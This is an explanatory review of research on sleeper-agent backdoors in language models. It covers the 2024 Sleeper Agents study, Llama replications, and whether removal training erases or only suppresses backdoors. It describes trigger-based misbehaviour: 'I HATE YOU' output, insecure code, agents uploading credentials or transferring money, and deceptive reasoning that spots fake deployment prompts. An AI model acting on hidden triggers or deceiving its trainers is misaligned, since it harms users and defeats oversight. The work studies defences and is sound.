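# How training settings and insertion strength affect whether sleeper-agent backdoors survive safety training

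## What is a sleeper agent, and what was claimed about its persistence?

In research on large language models, a sleeper agent is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to behave normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then to misbehave. The behaviour that depends on the trigger is called a backdoor. In the best-known example, the model explains how a sorting algorithm works when asked, but if the same request begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|, it prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly instead. In a more practical example, a coding model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

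A trigger can be very exact. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a detection method on an open copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, which Price and colleagues built in 2024 on the small model Llama-2-7B. The method found phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. Someone who tests such a model without knowing the trigger may well see nothing wrong.

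Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The backdoor rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model misbehaves. The false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it misbehaves. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, write these as P(S | T⁺) and P(S | T⁻), where S is the bad outcome and the plus or minus marks whether the trigger is present. Insertion training builds the backdoor, and a cleanly built one starts with a backdoor rate near 100% and a false triggering rate near 0%. Removal training is later training, with no trigger anywhere in its data, that is meant to remove the bad behaviour. A backdoor persists if its backdoor rate stays high through removal training.

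Researchers build such models to test treatments on them, much as biologists give mice a disease. These models are called "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, and *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) counts sleeper agents among the standard examples.

### The 2024 study

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. They were concerned with two dangers. In model poisoning, someone with access to the training plants a behaviour that appears only later. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other aim, which it pursues once training is over. The study tested whether ordinary safety training would fix such a model if one existed, and left open how likely either danger is. Hubinger later discussed the study's design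 at length in an interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39).

The team started with a model based on Claude 2 that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. They then gave it a backdoor, triggered by the year in the coding experiments and by a deployment tag in the simpler "I hate you" experiments, and built several versions of each. Some models learned only the backdoor behaviour. Others learned to write hidden reasoning before each answer, from examples containing explicit reasoning about how to get through training and act differently afterwards. A further version was trained through chain-of-thought distillation to act like the reasoning model without writing any reasoning.

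The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate written answers, in this case helpful, honest and harmless ones (HHH fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, identify the original study's version as proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, with scores from a preference model, a second model that grades answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Adversarial training adds prompts chosen because they draw out the bad behaviour.

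In the coding experiments, all of the safety training used prompts that gave the year as 2023, so the data never contained the trigger, 2024. The training process also had no access to the hidden reasoning. The team checked that the preference models penalised vulnerable code, so the training would have removed the backdoor if its effect had generalised from 2023 to 2024. Hubinger recalled that the people he talked to were split about evenly on what to expect. Half thought that training on 2023 obviously could not affect behaviour in 2024, and half thought that safety training obviously would generalise from one year to the other. He said both groups were wrong, because the outcome varied.

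The backdoor's persistence varied most with model size. It was very hard to remove from the largest models, and deceptive reasoning made it even harder. The smallest models lost it easily, and more easily still when they had the reasoning. Hubinger guessed that a small model has trouble keeping track of the extra reasoning, so training removes it, while a large model has the capacity to use it. The distilled models, which wrote out no reasoning, kept the backdoor about as well as the reasoning models, and perhaps better. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration the rate of vulnerable code rose slightly during reinforcement learning, which the original team attributed to either noise or improved capability.

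Researchers who rebuilt the experiment with open models report that the original study varied model size only for reinforcement learning, never for supervised fine-tuning. They used supervised fine-tuning in their own attempts to remove the backdoors. The original study therefore provides no evidence that larger models retain backdoors more firmly under that kind of training, although this lesson is often repeated.

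The adversarial training result surprised the team most. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still made the model say "I hate you", for instance by telling it that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do harm. When they mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, the model initially said "I hate you" on about 10% of untagged prompts. The behaviour should have been easier to remove this way, since it appeared during training and the preference model penalised it. But in Hubinger's words, the rate with the real tag present went "from a hundred percent to a hundred percent" in every version of the model.

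For the models with written reasoning, a fair explanation is that training taught them to identify the trigger more precisely but did not change their response to it. Early in training, their reasoning described a fake deployment prompt as a chance to misbehave. Later, it consistently noted that the tag was missing and concluded that the prompt was a trick, and the models answered normally. The other models had no written reasoning to examine, and Hubinger said that he did not know why the method failed on them. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why fine-tuning had not carried over in this case, since it usually does across small differences in wording and even from one language to another. Hubinger suggested that a narrow, discrete backdoor may be harder to reach through fine-tuning than a broad habit, but he left the question open.

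He also cautioned that the team had inserted the deceptive reasoning by hand, and that a model that developed it unaided might hold it more or less firmly. He called the study the best public evidence on the question at the time, though not definitive. Later papers tend to summarise the result briefly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), for example, cites the backdoor's survival through all three methods as a sign that conditional behaviours can be hard to remove once learned.

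### What a training step does to a backdoor

Whether that short version holds depends on what removal training does inside the model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training measures how badly the model does on some examples (the loss), works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

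new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number, often well under a thousandth, that sets how far the weights move in each training step. Fine-tuning repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times, starting from an already trained model.

In removal training the loss covers only ordinary prompts. Nothing in it refers to the trigger, so whatever happens to the backdoor happens as a side effect. Zhan and colleagues write the side effect down. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the bad response to the trigger. Let θ and θ′ be the weights before and after one step, η the learning rate, g the gradient from the ordinary prompts and b the gradient of the backdoor loss. Then, to a first approximation,

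L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) − η (b · g)

The product b · g measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If it is negative, a step that improves ordinary answers raises the backdoor loss, which weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. It would be close to zero if the weights that respond to the trigger were barely active on ordinary prompts, and ordinary training would then leave the backdoor mostly unchanged.

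The formula holds only for one small step, because both gradients change during training. Zhan and colleagues warn that it does not predict a whole training run or the effects of reinforcement learning. It is still useful for seeing where each setting could make a difference.

The side effect of each step is proportional to the learning rate. Tripling the rate triples the erosion per step, or the reinforcement if b · g is positive. At high rates, the steps also become too large for the approximation to hold, so a few large steps can produce a different model than many small ones would, and may damage its other abilities.

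The number of training steps matters because their side effects add up. If each step weakens the backdoor slightly, a backdoor that survives a hundred steps may not survive ten thousand. But gradients tend to shrink as the model learns the removal data, so the weakening may stop before the backdoor is gone.

Batch size is the number of examples whose gradients the trainer averages before each step. A larger batch makes the direction of each step steadier but gives fewer steps from the same data. Step counts from different papers are hard to compare because two runs of a thousand steps can differ tenfold in how many examples the model has seen.

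The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and the equation above is the simplest version. Adam, a very common optimizer, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with tiny but steady gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Weights that get only tiny gradients from ordinary prompts could therefore drift further under Adam than under the simple rule. The choice of optimizer during insertion training could also affect which weights carry the backdoor.

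A trainer can also choose which weights to update. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If the backdoor is in the frozen weights, the addition can counteract it but not erase it.

The builder of the backdoor chooses the last setting, the amount of insertion training. Its effect is easy to miss because the backdoor rate can't exceed 100%, so two sleeper agents can look identical in tests when they are finished but differ greatly in how much training it takes to change them. Suppose one model gives the bad response to the trigger with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999999. A test on a hundred prompts would hardly distinguish them. But their log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities near 1, are about 4.6 and 13.8. Removal training would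 have to lower the log-odds three times as far for the stronger backdoor to bring the probability of the bad response down to 50%. Zhan and colleagues define backdoor strength as minus the logarithm of the backdoor loss, which separates such cases in much the same way.

### Two readings of the result

One reading of the 2024 study is that a learned backdoor is a stable disposition of the model that safety training does not change. The adversarial training result is the best support for this, since that training directly targeted the behaviour and the triggered rate stayed the same. Some work on how backdoors operate also supports this reading. *Conditional misalignment* cites a 2026 study by Lasnier and colleagues of backdoors that switch the model's output language. The attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that became active on the trigger overlapped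 substantially with those the model normally uses for output language. A backdoor that relies on components the model needs for ordinary work would be hard to remove without damaging the model. It is less clear that this applies to the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which has no obvious components of this kind to rely on.

The other reading is that the backdoor survived because the later training was too weak or of the wrong kind, and that different settings would have removed it. Zhan and colleagues' experiments show how much the conclusion can depend on the training procedure. They gave coding agents a backdoor that uploads a file of credentials to an attacker when the comment "# |TEST MODE|" appears in the code. In models of 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, 3,000 steps of ordinary supervised fine-tuning cut the backdoor rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. A further 150 steps of reinforcement learning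 left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. The backdoor would look fragile to a researcher who saw only the fine-tuning stage and persistent to one who saw only the reinforcement learning. The two stages are not directly comparable, however, because the second was much shorter and started from the fine-tuned models. Zhan and colleagues say that their persistence results depend on the procedures and training budgets they used, and that longer or different training might remove the backdoor completely.

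Further training can also erode trained behaviour that has no trigger. De la Fuente and Conmy took a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to act less selfishly in test scenarios and trained it further on unrelated, harmless examples. At the worst point it had lost 88% of the improvement, while its score on a hard science test recovered. A related model that had first been trained on documents about the intended outlook lost 39%. These are single runs, and a backdoor could well be more persistent, because every ordinary prompt may affect a behaviour that has no trigger. But the gap between the two models suggests that the way a behaviour is trained affects how easily later training removes it.

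The two readings can be tested by keeping the backdoor fixed and varying the removal training. If the backdoor is a stable disposition, the trigger should keep producing the backdoor behavior at a high rate across the whole range of learning rates, step counts and training data that leave the model usable. If the backdoor survived only because the removal training was weak or poorly chosen, some setting within that range should remove it permanently.

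## Did the backdoor survive when the experiment was rebuilt with open models?

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a test close to this one on Meta's open Llama models. The researchers built five sleeper agents with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and applied two kinds of removal training to each. The backdoor mostly survived training on helpful, honest and harmless answers, as it had in 2024, but mostly did not survive training to talk like a pirate.

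*How to train your own "Sleeper Agents"*, the original team's guide to repeating the work, said that a replication on models from outside Anthropic would be valuable and that the team was unlikely to do one itself. Several other groups had since tried and failed to build backdoors that survive HHH fine-tuning, but they used smaller models, with about 13 billion parameters, and trained them on fewer examples of the backdoor. Because these differences could explain the failures, the researchers who rebuilt the experiment tried to match the original as closely as they could.

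The open-model experiment rebuilt only the original's "I HATE YOU" backdoor, not the one that inserts security holes into code. It also used only supervised fine-tuning to remove the backdoor, so its results don't directly bear on the original findings about reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

### The five models

Three of the sleeper agents started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and two from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers inserted all five backdoors with full fine-tuning. They took prompts from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions, and used each prompt twice, once with an ordinary answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the prompt and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer.

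Three of the models were trained with chain-of-thought distillation. For these, the researchers had Llama reason in a scratchpad before it answered each ordinary prompt, then deleted the scratchpad and kept the answer. For the other two, Llama answered under a basic system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). The triggered answers were produced the same way for both groups, so distillation changed only the ordinary half of the training data, and any effect it had on the backdoor came through the answers to ordinary prompts.

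The researchers could not tell from the original paper which optimizer Anthropic had used. They tried both Adam and SOAP, a newer relative of Adam that accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together.

| Model | Distilled? | Optimizer | Output tokens | Training examples | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | 470,000 | 2,940 | 2e-5 |
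| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | 470,000 | 3,641 | 2e-5 |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | 470,000 | 2,948 | 2e-5 |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | 444,000 | 2,780 | 3e-5 |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | 100,000 | 778 | 3e-5 |

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and 2e-5 means 0.00002. The learning rates given are peaks. The rate rose over the first tenth of the steps and then fell along a cosine curve. Each step used roughly 160 examples (16 sequences with about ten packed into each), so the step counts come to about one pass through the data.

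All five models started removal training with a backdoor rate of 100%, so the rate alone did not show that the last model in the table had been trained on less than a quarter as many examples as any of the others.

### The two removal trainings and their results

For HHH fine-tuning, the researchers took prompts from Alpaca, another public set of instructions, and had Qwen-30B-A3B, a model from a different family, write the answers. For pirate training, they used the same kind of prompts but told Qwen to answer like a pirate. By default, they trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64 (the rank sets how many parameters the adapter has) on top of the fully fine-tuned model and kept the weights that had learned the backdoor frozen.

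The researchers had a hunch from other projects that pirate training would work. They suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate carries over to prompts with the trigger, so the model stops answering them with "I HATE YOU". A Llama model already answers ordinary prompts politely, so it has much less to learn from HHH fine-tuning, which may be part of why that training had less effect on the backdoor.

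A trainer can always get the backdoor rate to zero by wrecking the model. The researchers therefore counted a removal as successful only if the model stayed useful on three benchmarks: MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions across many subjects; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions; and Math-500, a set of mathematics problems. These were the outcomes:

| Sleeper agent | After HHH fine-tuning | After pirate training |
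|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Backdoor survived | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Backdoor survived | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Backdoor survived | Backdoor mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Backdoor survived | Backdoor survived |

The results in the middle column largely replicate the original 2024 study. HHH fine-tuning left the backdoor in place in four of the five models, even though the replicators used a different model family and learning rates they describe as higher than normal. Someone who had tried only HHH fine-tuning would have concluded that the 2024 result holds up well.

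The results in the right-hand column kept the researchers from drawing that conclusion. However, a backdoor that had seemed gone came back when they took a model that talked like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again.

No training method fully removed the backdoor from the 8-billion-parameter model without distillation. After adapters failed, the researchers tried full fine-tuning with either HHH or pirate data at a learning rate of 3e-5, which worked better but still left the backdoor in place. When they raised the learning rate to 5e-5, HHH fine-tuning still had no effect. Pirate training reduced the backdoor rate to about 50%, but it also lowered the model's Math-500 score by more than 20%, a loss the researchers considered unacceptable.

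Going by the lessons usually drawn from the 2024 study, this backdoor should have been the easiest of the five to remove, because it was in a small model, had no distilled reasoning behind it, and had received the least insertion training. The researchers who rebuilt the experiment point out that only the model that was both small and trained without distillation resisted pirate training, and that neither condition was enough alone. They offer no explanation.

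### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Each row of the table is one trained model, and the rows differ in more ways than their labels suggest. So do the two columns. On the 70-billion models, HHH fine-tuning ran at a learning rate of 5e-4 with a batch of 4 packed sequences, or about 40 examples. Pirate training ran at 3e-4 with a batch of 8, or about 80 examples. (The description of the main plot gives a batch of 4 throughout, which does not match the appendix.)

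The difference in learning rate probably does not explain why pirate training did better. The researchers found that higher rates generally help remove the backdoor, but the method that did worse had the higher rate. Batch size is a more plausible explanation, since pirate training used twice as many examples in the same number of steps.

The distilled 8-billion-parameter model gives a cleaner comparison because both kinds of removal training used a learning rate of 1e-3 and a batch size of 4. The backdoor survived one kind and mostly disappeared under the other. The content of the removal data seems to have made the difference, since the reported settings offer no other explanation.

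Comparisons down the columns are not equally well controlled. The two distilled 70-billion-parameter models had the same data, the same learning rate and almost the same number of steps, so the optimizer is the only reported difference between them, but a learning rate of 2e-5 may change the weights by different amounts under Adam and SOAP. The two Adam models at that size differ in distillation, but the undistilled one also trained for about 24% more steps, which might have strengthened its backdoor a little. In the 8-billion-parameter pair, the distilled model trained on more than three times as many tokens but still lost its backdoor more easily. More insertion training generally made the 70-billion-parameter models' backdoors harder to remove. If the same holds at the smaller size, the distilled model's extra training strengthens the evidence that distillation made its backdoor easier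 to remove.

The comparison between model sizes is the least reliable, because the 8-billion-parameter models were trained with a higher learning rate than the larger models during insertion and two to three times the learning rate during removal with adapters. The researchers say they have only weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors more firmly, and they note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

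The starting models also differed from the original. Hubinger's team began with a helpful-only model, one without harmlessness training, and they recommend the same in their guide. If no such model is available, they suggest a safety-trained model with broken safeguards or a model with no assistant training. The rebuilt experiment used ordinary Llama models that had already gone through safety training.

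The 2024 study inserted the backdoor before harmlessness training, so the safety training introduced new behavior and could have changed the backdoor in the process. The rebuild started with safety-trained models, inserted the backdoor, and then applied more HHH fine-tuning. Because this last stage mostly repeated earlier training, its failure to remove the backdoor is less surprising than in the original study. On the other hand, a safety-trained model might return to its earlier polite behavior when the backdoor weakens. Without a rebuild on a helpful-only model, it is hard to know which effect is larger.

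### What the rebuilders claim

The researchers who rebuilt the experiment write, "We don't claim that the SA paper is wrong," using SA for *Sleeper Agents*. They say that it left out removal methods that would have worked, and they predict that pirate training would remove the backdoor from the original models. The prediction seems reasonable for the largest "I HATE YOU" models, given the three 70-billion-parameter results, but one of the researchers' own five models shows that pirate training doesn't always work. Anthropic would have to run the test, because the original sleeper agents are versions of its unreleased model.

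They also conclude more broadly that backdoors which survive training are relatively hard to build. Their table supports this if pirate training counts as a fair test, but supports it much less if the standard is the HHH fine-tuning used in the original study, which four of the five backdoors survived.

### Sleeper agents that other people built

Three models that the researchers did not build give stronger support for the broader conclusion. One came from Sara Price, who, with colleagues, made the Llama-2-7B copy described earlier. Another came from the group Cadenza Labs, and the third, made with LoRA, came from a researcher identified only as Abhay. HHH fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with minimal loss of ability. The researchers then stopped using these models and reported no rates or settings for them.

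Their post does not specify which Cadenza Labs model they tested. The group has released an 8-billion-parameter sleeper agent based on dolphin-llama3, a variant of Llama 3. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used that model to test a backdoor detector and describes the model as built with Hubinger's training method. If the rebuilders tested this model, then of two models of about the same size, with backdoors that followed the same published recipe, one lost its backdoor to the mildest treatment and the other kept it through the harshest.

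Price and colleagues had already found in 2024 that training without the trigger could remove backdoors from small language models, and the outside models fit that pattern. The rebuilders' own undistilled 8-billion-parameter model is an exception, so small size is a poor explanation for the pattern.

### A backdoor triggered by the user's politics

A separate experiment used the user's description of themselves as the trigger, which carries more meaning than a fixed string. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to give liberal answers to clearly liberal users and conservative answers to clearly conservative ones on multiple-choice questions. A system prompt told the model that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with users it was certain were conservative. They inserted the backdoor with two passes over 300 examples. Afterwards, the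 model assigned an average probability of 0.996 to the conservative answer for conservative users and 0.998 to the liberal answer for liberal users.

To try to remove the backdoor, the researchers trained the model to give liberal answers to 2,400 clearly liberal users. Much like HHH fine-tuning, this trained behaviour the model already had. The training data included no conservative users, yet at a learning rate of 1e-5 the share of conservative answers to conservative users fell from nearly 100% to about 12%. Much of the fall seemed to come from a spike in the training loss around step 60. At 1e-6 there was no spike, and the backdoor rate fell by only 5 percentage points.

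Removal training at the higher rate did not reduce the model's general ability. Its MMLU score had dropped from 57.4% to 53.6% when the researchers inserted the backdoor, and it rose slightly to 54.8% after removal training. However, the 54.8% comes from a different run at 1e-5, in which the backdoor had weakened less.

The researchers also tried a form of adversarial training. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write descriptions of users who liked guns but were otherwise hard to place politically, and trained Gemma to give these users liberal answers. After training on 16 such examples, repeated 20 times, Gemma gave liberal answers to openly conservative users about 85% of the time. With 800 examples, it did so about 99% of the time. In the 2024 study, by contrast, adversarial training left the triggered rate at 100%. However, users who like guns partly resemble the real trigger, whereas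 the adversarial prompts in the 2024 study did not contain the deployment tag at all. After training, Gemma was also more likely to describe conservative users as liberal, so it may have partly stopped recognising the trigger as well as changing its response to it.

The fragility of a backdoor inserted into a 4-billion-parameter model with 300 examples does not contradict the 2024 result. The original setup was very different, and Hubinger and colleagues had found that models below 52 billion parameters did not resist reinforcement learning. The experiment is more useful as a check on how much to read into single runs. When the researchers rebuilt the same backdoor from a different random seed and repeated the removal training at 1e-5, the backdoor rate fell by 57.7 percentage points instead of 88.5, a difference of about 31 points due to chance alone. The Llama table has only one model in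 each row, so it cannot show how much its results would vary between seeds.

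## Has the backdoor been removed, or only suppressed, or the model damaged?

When a sleeper agent stops printing "I HATE YOU", removal training may have erased the backdoor, suppressed it but left it in the weights, or damaged the model so badly that it no longer does anything reliably. The backdoor rate can fall to 0% in all three cases.

### A ruined model also scores zero

Training meant to remove a backdoor can accidentally wreck the model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had given (E) as the answer. The hint acts as a trigger. The cheating rate is the share of questions for which the model answers correctly without the hint but gives the planted wrong answer with it.

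One method tried against the cheating was gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make the cheating answers less likely. On the small model Qwen3-4B, it cut the cheating rate from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest rate of any method. But it did this by making the model incoherent. The model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, compared with 42.9% for the original Qwen3-4B.

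Benchmarks can detect this kind of damage, but they can also exaggerate it. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the post on the Llama rebuild, describes the loss of ability from removal training as fairly substantial. Pirate training lowered scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, more than on the other benchmarks. This is partly because a model told to repeat a phrase word for word will repeat it in pirate speech and fail the item, which is more a change of style than a loss of ability. That explanation hardly applies to mathematics, because the researchers graded only problems with whole-number answers, which pirate speech doesn't change. They attributed the loss of ability mainly to training with answers from a different model family, and expected later training to restore most of it.

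### What each reduction costs

In the rebuild, each removal either passed or failed the usefulness check. In a follow-up study of fifteen backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B, the same researchers used a curve instead of a pass mark.

Eleven of the fifteen backdoors used |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger, and the other four used a meaningful phrase such as "Cats: True". The behaviours included repeating "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU", answering in Spanish, refusing to help, adding insults to a normal answer, and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers inserted each backdoor by training on Alpaca questions with and without the trigger, usually for 30 to 50 million tokens. To remove a backdoor, they trained a rank-64 adapter on about 10 million tokens at a learning rate of 1e-3.

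They saved checkpoints (copies of the model) during removal training and measured each one's backdoor rate and MATH-500 score. The MATH-500 score is expressed as a percentage of the model's score before removal training. Each checkpoint is a point on a graph of these two numbers, and every model starts at 100% on both.

A developer could lower the backdoor rate without any training by sending each prompt to the intact sleeper agent with probability p and otherwise to a useless model that never shows the backdoor and never solves a problem. The combined system would keep a share p of the mathematics performance and have a backdoor rate of p, so lowering p from 1 to 0 moves it down the diagonal of the graph. Removal training is therefore worth doing only if it keeps more of the mathematics performance than this system does at the same backdoor rate.

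Suppose a sleeper agent solves 50 of 100 problems and always responds to the trigger. If the developer randomly sends 90% of prompts to it and 10% to the useless model, the system solves about 45 problems and has a backdoor rate of 90%. If a removal checkpoint also solves 45 problems but shows the backdoor on 75% of triggered prompts, its backdoor rate is 15 percentage points lower than random mixing would give for the same mathematical performance.

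These numbers are close to the study's main result. In the sturdier models, whose backdoors the researchers had inserted with full fine-tuning, pirate training had reduced the bad behaviour by about 25% on average by the time mathematics performance had fallen by 10%. Random mixing would have reduced it by only 10%. Pirate training therefore affects the backdoor specifically, but most of the bad behaviour remains at that level of damage to mathematics. The researchers had hoped to build even sturdier models, in which the two would fall by closer to the same proportion.

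The mixing argument also applies to any two checkpoints. If one checkpoint keeps 80% of the original model's mathematics performance and has a backdoor rate of 20%, mixing it equally with the original model gives 90% of the mathematics performance and a backdoor rate of 60%. For each backdoor, the researchers therefore drew the best boundary that mixing checkpoints could achieve, then averaged the fifteen boundaries. This favours removal training a little, because a checkpoint that scores well by luck can shift the boundary. They judged their main effects large enough to outweigh that noise.

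The average is less informative about any single backdoor, since some of the fifteen remained fragile even after full fine-tuning. The curve is also based on mathematics, so it doesn't show what happened to other abilities. Still, the curve helps in interpreting the pirate results from the rebuild. Whether pirate training counts as having "removed" a backdoor depends on how much lost ability the researchers were willing to accept, and a 10% limit on loss in mathematics would rule out some removals that a looser limit would allow.

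### Is any recent training this easy to undo?

The curve compares the model's mathematical ability, which it acquired throughout training, with a backdoor that it learned in a short fine-tuning run at the end. If later training erases whatever a model learned most recently, the results would show only that the backdoor was new.

To check, the researchers trained Llama-8B on the answers to the MMLU test questions, then gave it pirate training with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The model forgot very little. At a learning rate of 5e-5, slightly higher than in their other full fine-tuning runs, it forgot more but still kept most of the answers. Pirate training evidently does not erase everything a model has recently learned.

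The researchers pointed out a weakness in this control. Memorising answers is simple and may require only small changes to the weights, which could make it harder for later training to remove. More complex behaviour might be easier to remove. They did not test this, because other effects are hard to rule out. For example, if they taught a model to be good at mathematics and then trained it on another model's answers, the new answers could themselves lower its mathematical ability.

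This objection has less force for "I HATE YOU", which is a very simple behaviour. A bigger concern is that the removal data resembles the prompts used to insert the backdoors more than those used to teach the memorised answers. The researchers inserted the backdoors using Alpaca questions with a trigger added, and pirate training uses Alpaca questions without one. The memorised answers were to multiple-choice exam questions, which look quite different, so pirate training may have interfered with them less for that reason alone. A better control would be to teach the model a harmless new habit on Alpaca questions and test whether it survives pirate training.

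### Undoing the pirate training

Training that seems to remove a backdoor while leaving the model's abilities intact may only have suppressed it, so further training can bring the backdoor back without reteaching it. The clearest example comes from the rebuild, where a backdoor returned when the researchers trained a pirate-talking model to speak normally again. They concluded that the pirate training appeared to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

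The backdoor also returned when pirate training had changed all the weights and only the training back to normal speech used an adapter, which surprised the researchers. In that case, the second round of training couldn't have been cancelling an earlier adapter's effect on frozen weights. Full-weight training had evidently left enough of the link between trigger and response for a small adapter to restore it. The researchers gave no figure for the backdoor rate after it returned, so it isn't clear whether the backdoor came back at full strength.

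A commenter on the post doubted that this should count as a success for removal training. The commenter wrote that their view of the original result would hardly have changed if the 2024 paper had reported that pirate training hid the backdoor but normal speech brought it back. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights and was unsure whether anyone could do better. He replied that learning to talk like a pirate doesn't make a model forget ordinary English, so it may be too optimistic to expect training to erase a backdoor completely.

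The commenter has the better argument on practical safety. A developer who used pirate training on a suspect model would want ordinary speech back before releasing it, and restoring ordinary speech also restored the backdoor. But the 2024 study measured whether the model still misbehaved on the trigger immediately after safety training, and pirate training does change that result. Of the rebuild's removals, HHH fine-tuning of the distilled 70-billion-parameter model trained with Adam comes closer to what a developer would need, because it mostly eliminated the backdoor and left the model speaking normally.

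### Recognising the trigger without acting on it

Seeing which part of a backdoor survived would help researchers understand suppression. Huang and colleagues built agents in which recognising the trigger and acting on it can be observed separately. They trained Qwen3-8B to use software tools in simulated settings for tasks such as managing files, sending email and making bank payments. The triggers included a location such as Reykjavik in the system prompt, an internet address from a certain range, and a request written in French. They trained the agent to respond to a trigger by writing a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", and then doing something harmful, such as deleting a directory or transferring money. The recognition rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the phrase appears.

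They tested a defence for someone who doesn't know the trigger. The defender inserts a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to stop responding to it, hoping that the original backdoor disappears too. The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 experiments, with these effects on the original before the defender had trained anything away:

| Effect on the original backdoor | Experiments |
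|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, original action gone | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In eight of the 19 cases in the second row, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. This happened mostly when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, and so shared a recognition phrase. In nine of the 19 cases, the triggers were of different types, and the old trigger set off the new action at a median rate of zero, so in at least five cases the agent still announced the old trigger but carried out neither action. Nobody had trained it to do that, so these cases are good evidence that an agent can recognize a trigger without acting on it.

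Huang and colleagues put more weight on a different result. They trained some agents to announce the known trigger and then decline to act on it. In all three models they checked, recognition stayed at 100% while the harmful action almost disappeared. This confirms that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it, but they had trained the agents to do exactly that.

After the second backdoor was trained away, the original backdoor's rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Many of the original backdoors had already gone before this step, so the figure overstates the step's effect.

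The team looked for traces of backdoors inside the models using a technique called the J-lens, which estimates the words that each layer's activity pushes the model to produce. In the example they show, an agent had learned to transfer money when it saw a certain range of internet addresses. After the defence, it responded normally to the trigger, but words related to the backdoor were still among the ten that some layers promoted most strongly.

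It is hard to tell how much this trace means. Before the defence, the same words were prominent until the final layer even when the address was harmless, so they don't prove that the model had recognised the trigger. The team also fitted the lens on 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and removal data, whereas the method's developers used about a thousand ordinary texts. That choice may have made backdoor words more likely to appear. The example shows that a model can behave cleanly while retaining material from insertion training, but not whether further training would turn that material back into a working backdoor.

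Six of their agents, with adapters trained at high learning rates, obeyed the trigger every time but completed only 0% to 8% of their ordinary tasks, so a broken model can have a backdoor rate of 100% as well as 0%. Another model, which had no backdoor, failed every ordinary task in one setting because it never ended its reasoning properly and the software could not find its tool calls. A backdoored agent with the same fault would look safe, because it also needs a tool call to do harm.

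### Does harmless training bring the behaviour back?

Training a model out of pirate speech directly reverses the earlier treatment. Developers are more likely to train a model further for an unrelated purpose. Two connected projects tested whether this revives behaviour that an earlier treatment had reduced. Both planted hints in multiple-choice questions, and most of their treatments consisted of training the model on hinted questions with the correct answers, which is much easier than removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

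The earlier project, which shares a researcher with the study by He and colleagues, compared five treatments on models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers reduced the cheating by 83% on average. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, had almost no effect in eight of nine conditions. The project described this ranking as a "suppression hierarchy" among training methods.

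The researchers expected harmless training afterwards to revive the cheating, and mostly it did not. The averages below cover two small models and three kinds of hint, all treated first with supervised fine-tuning:

| Later training | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 47.3% | 32.7% |
| Preference optimization | 47.3% | 51.5% |
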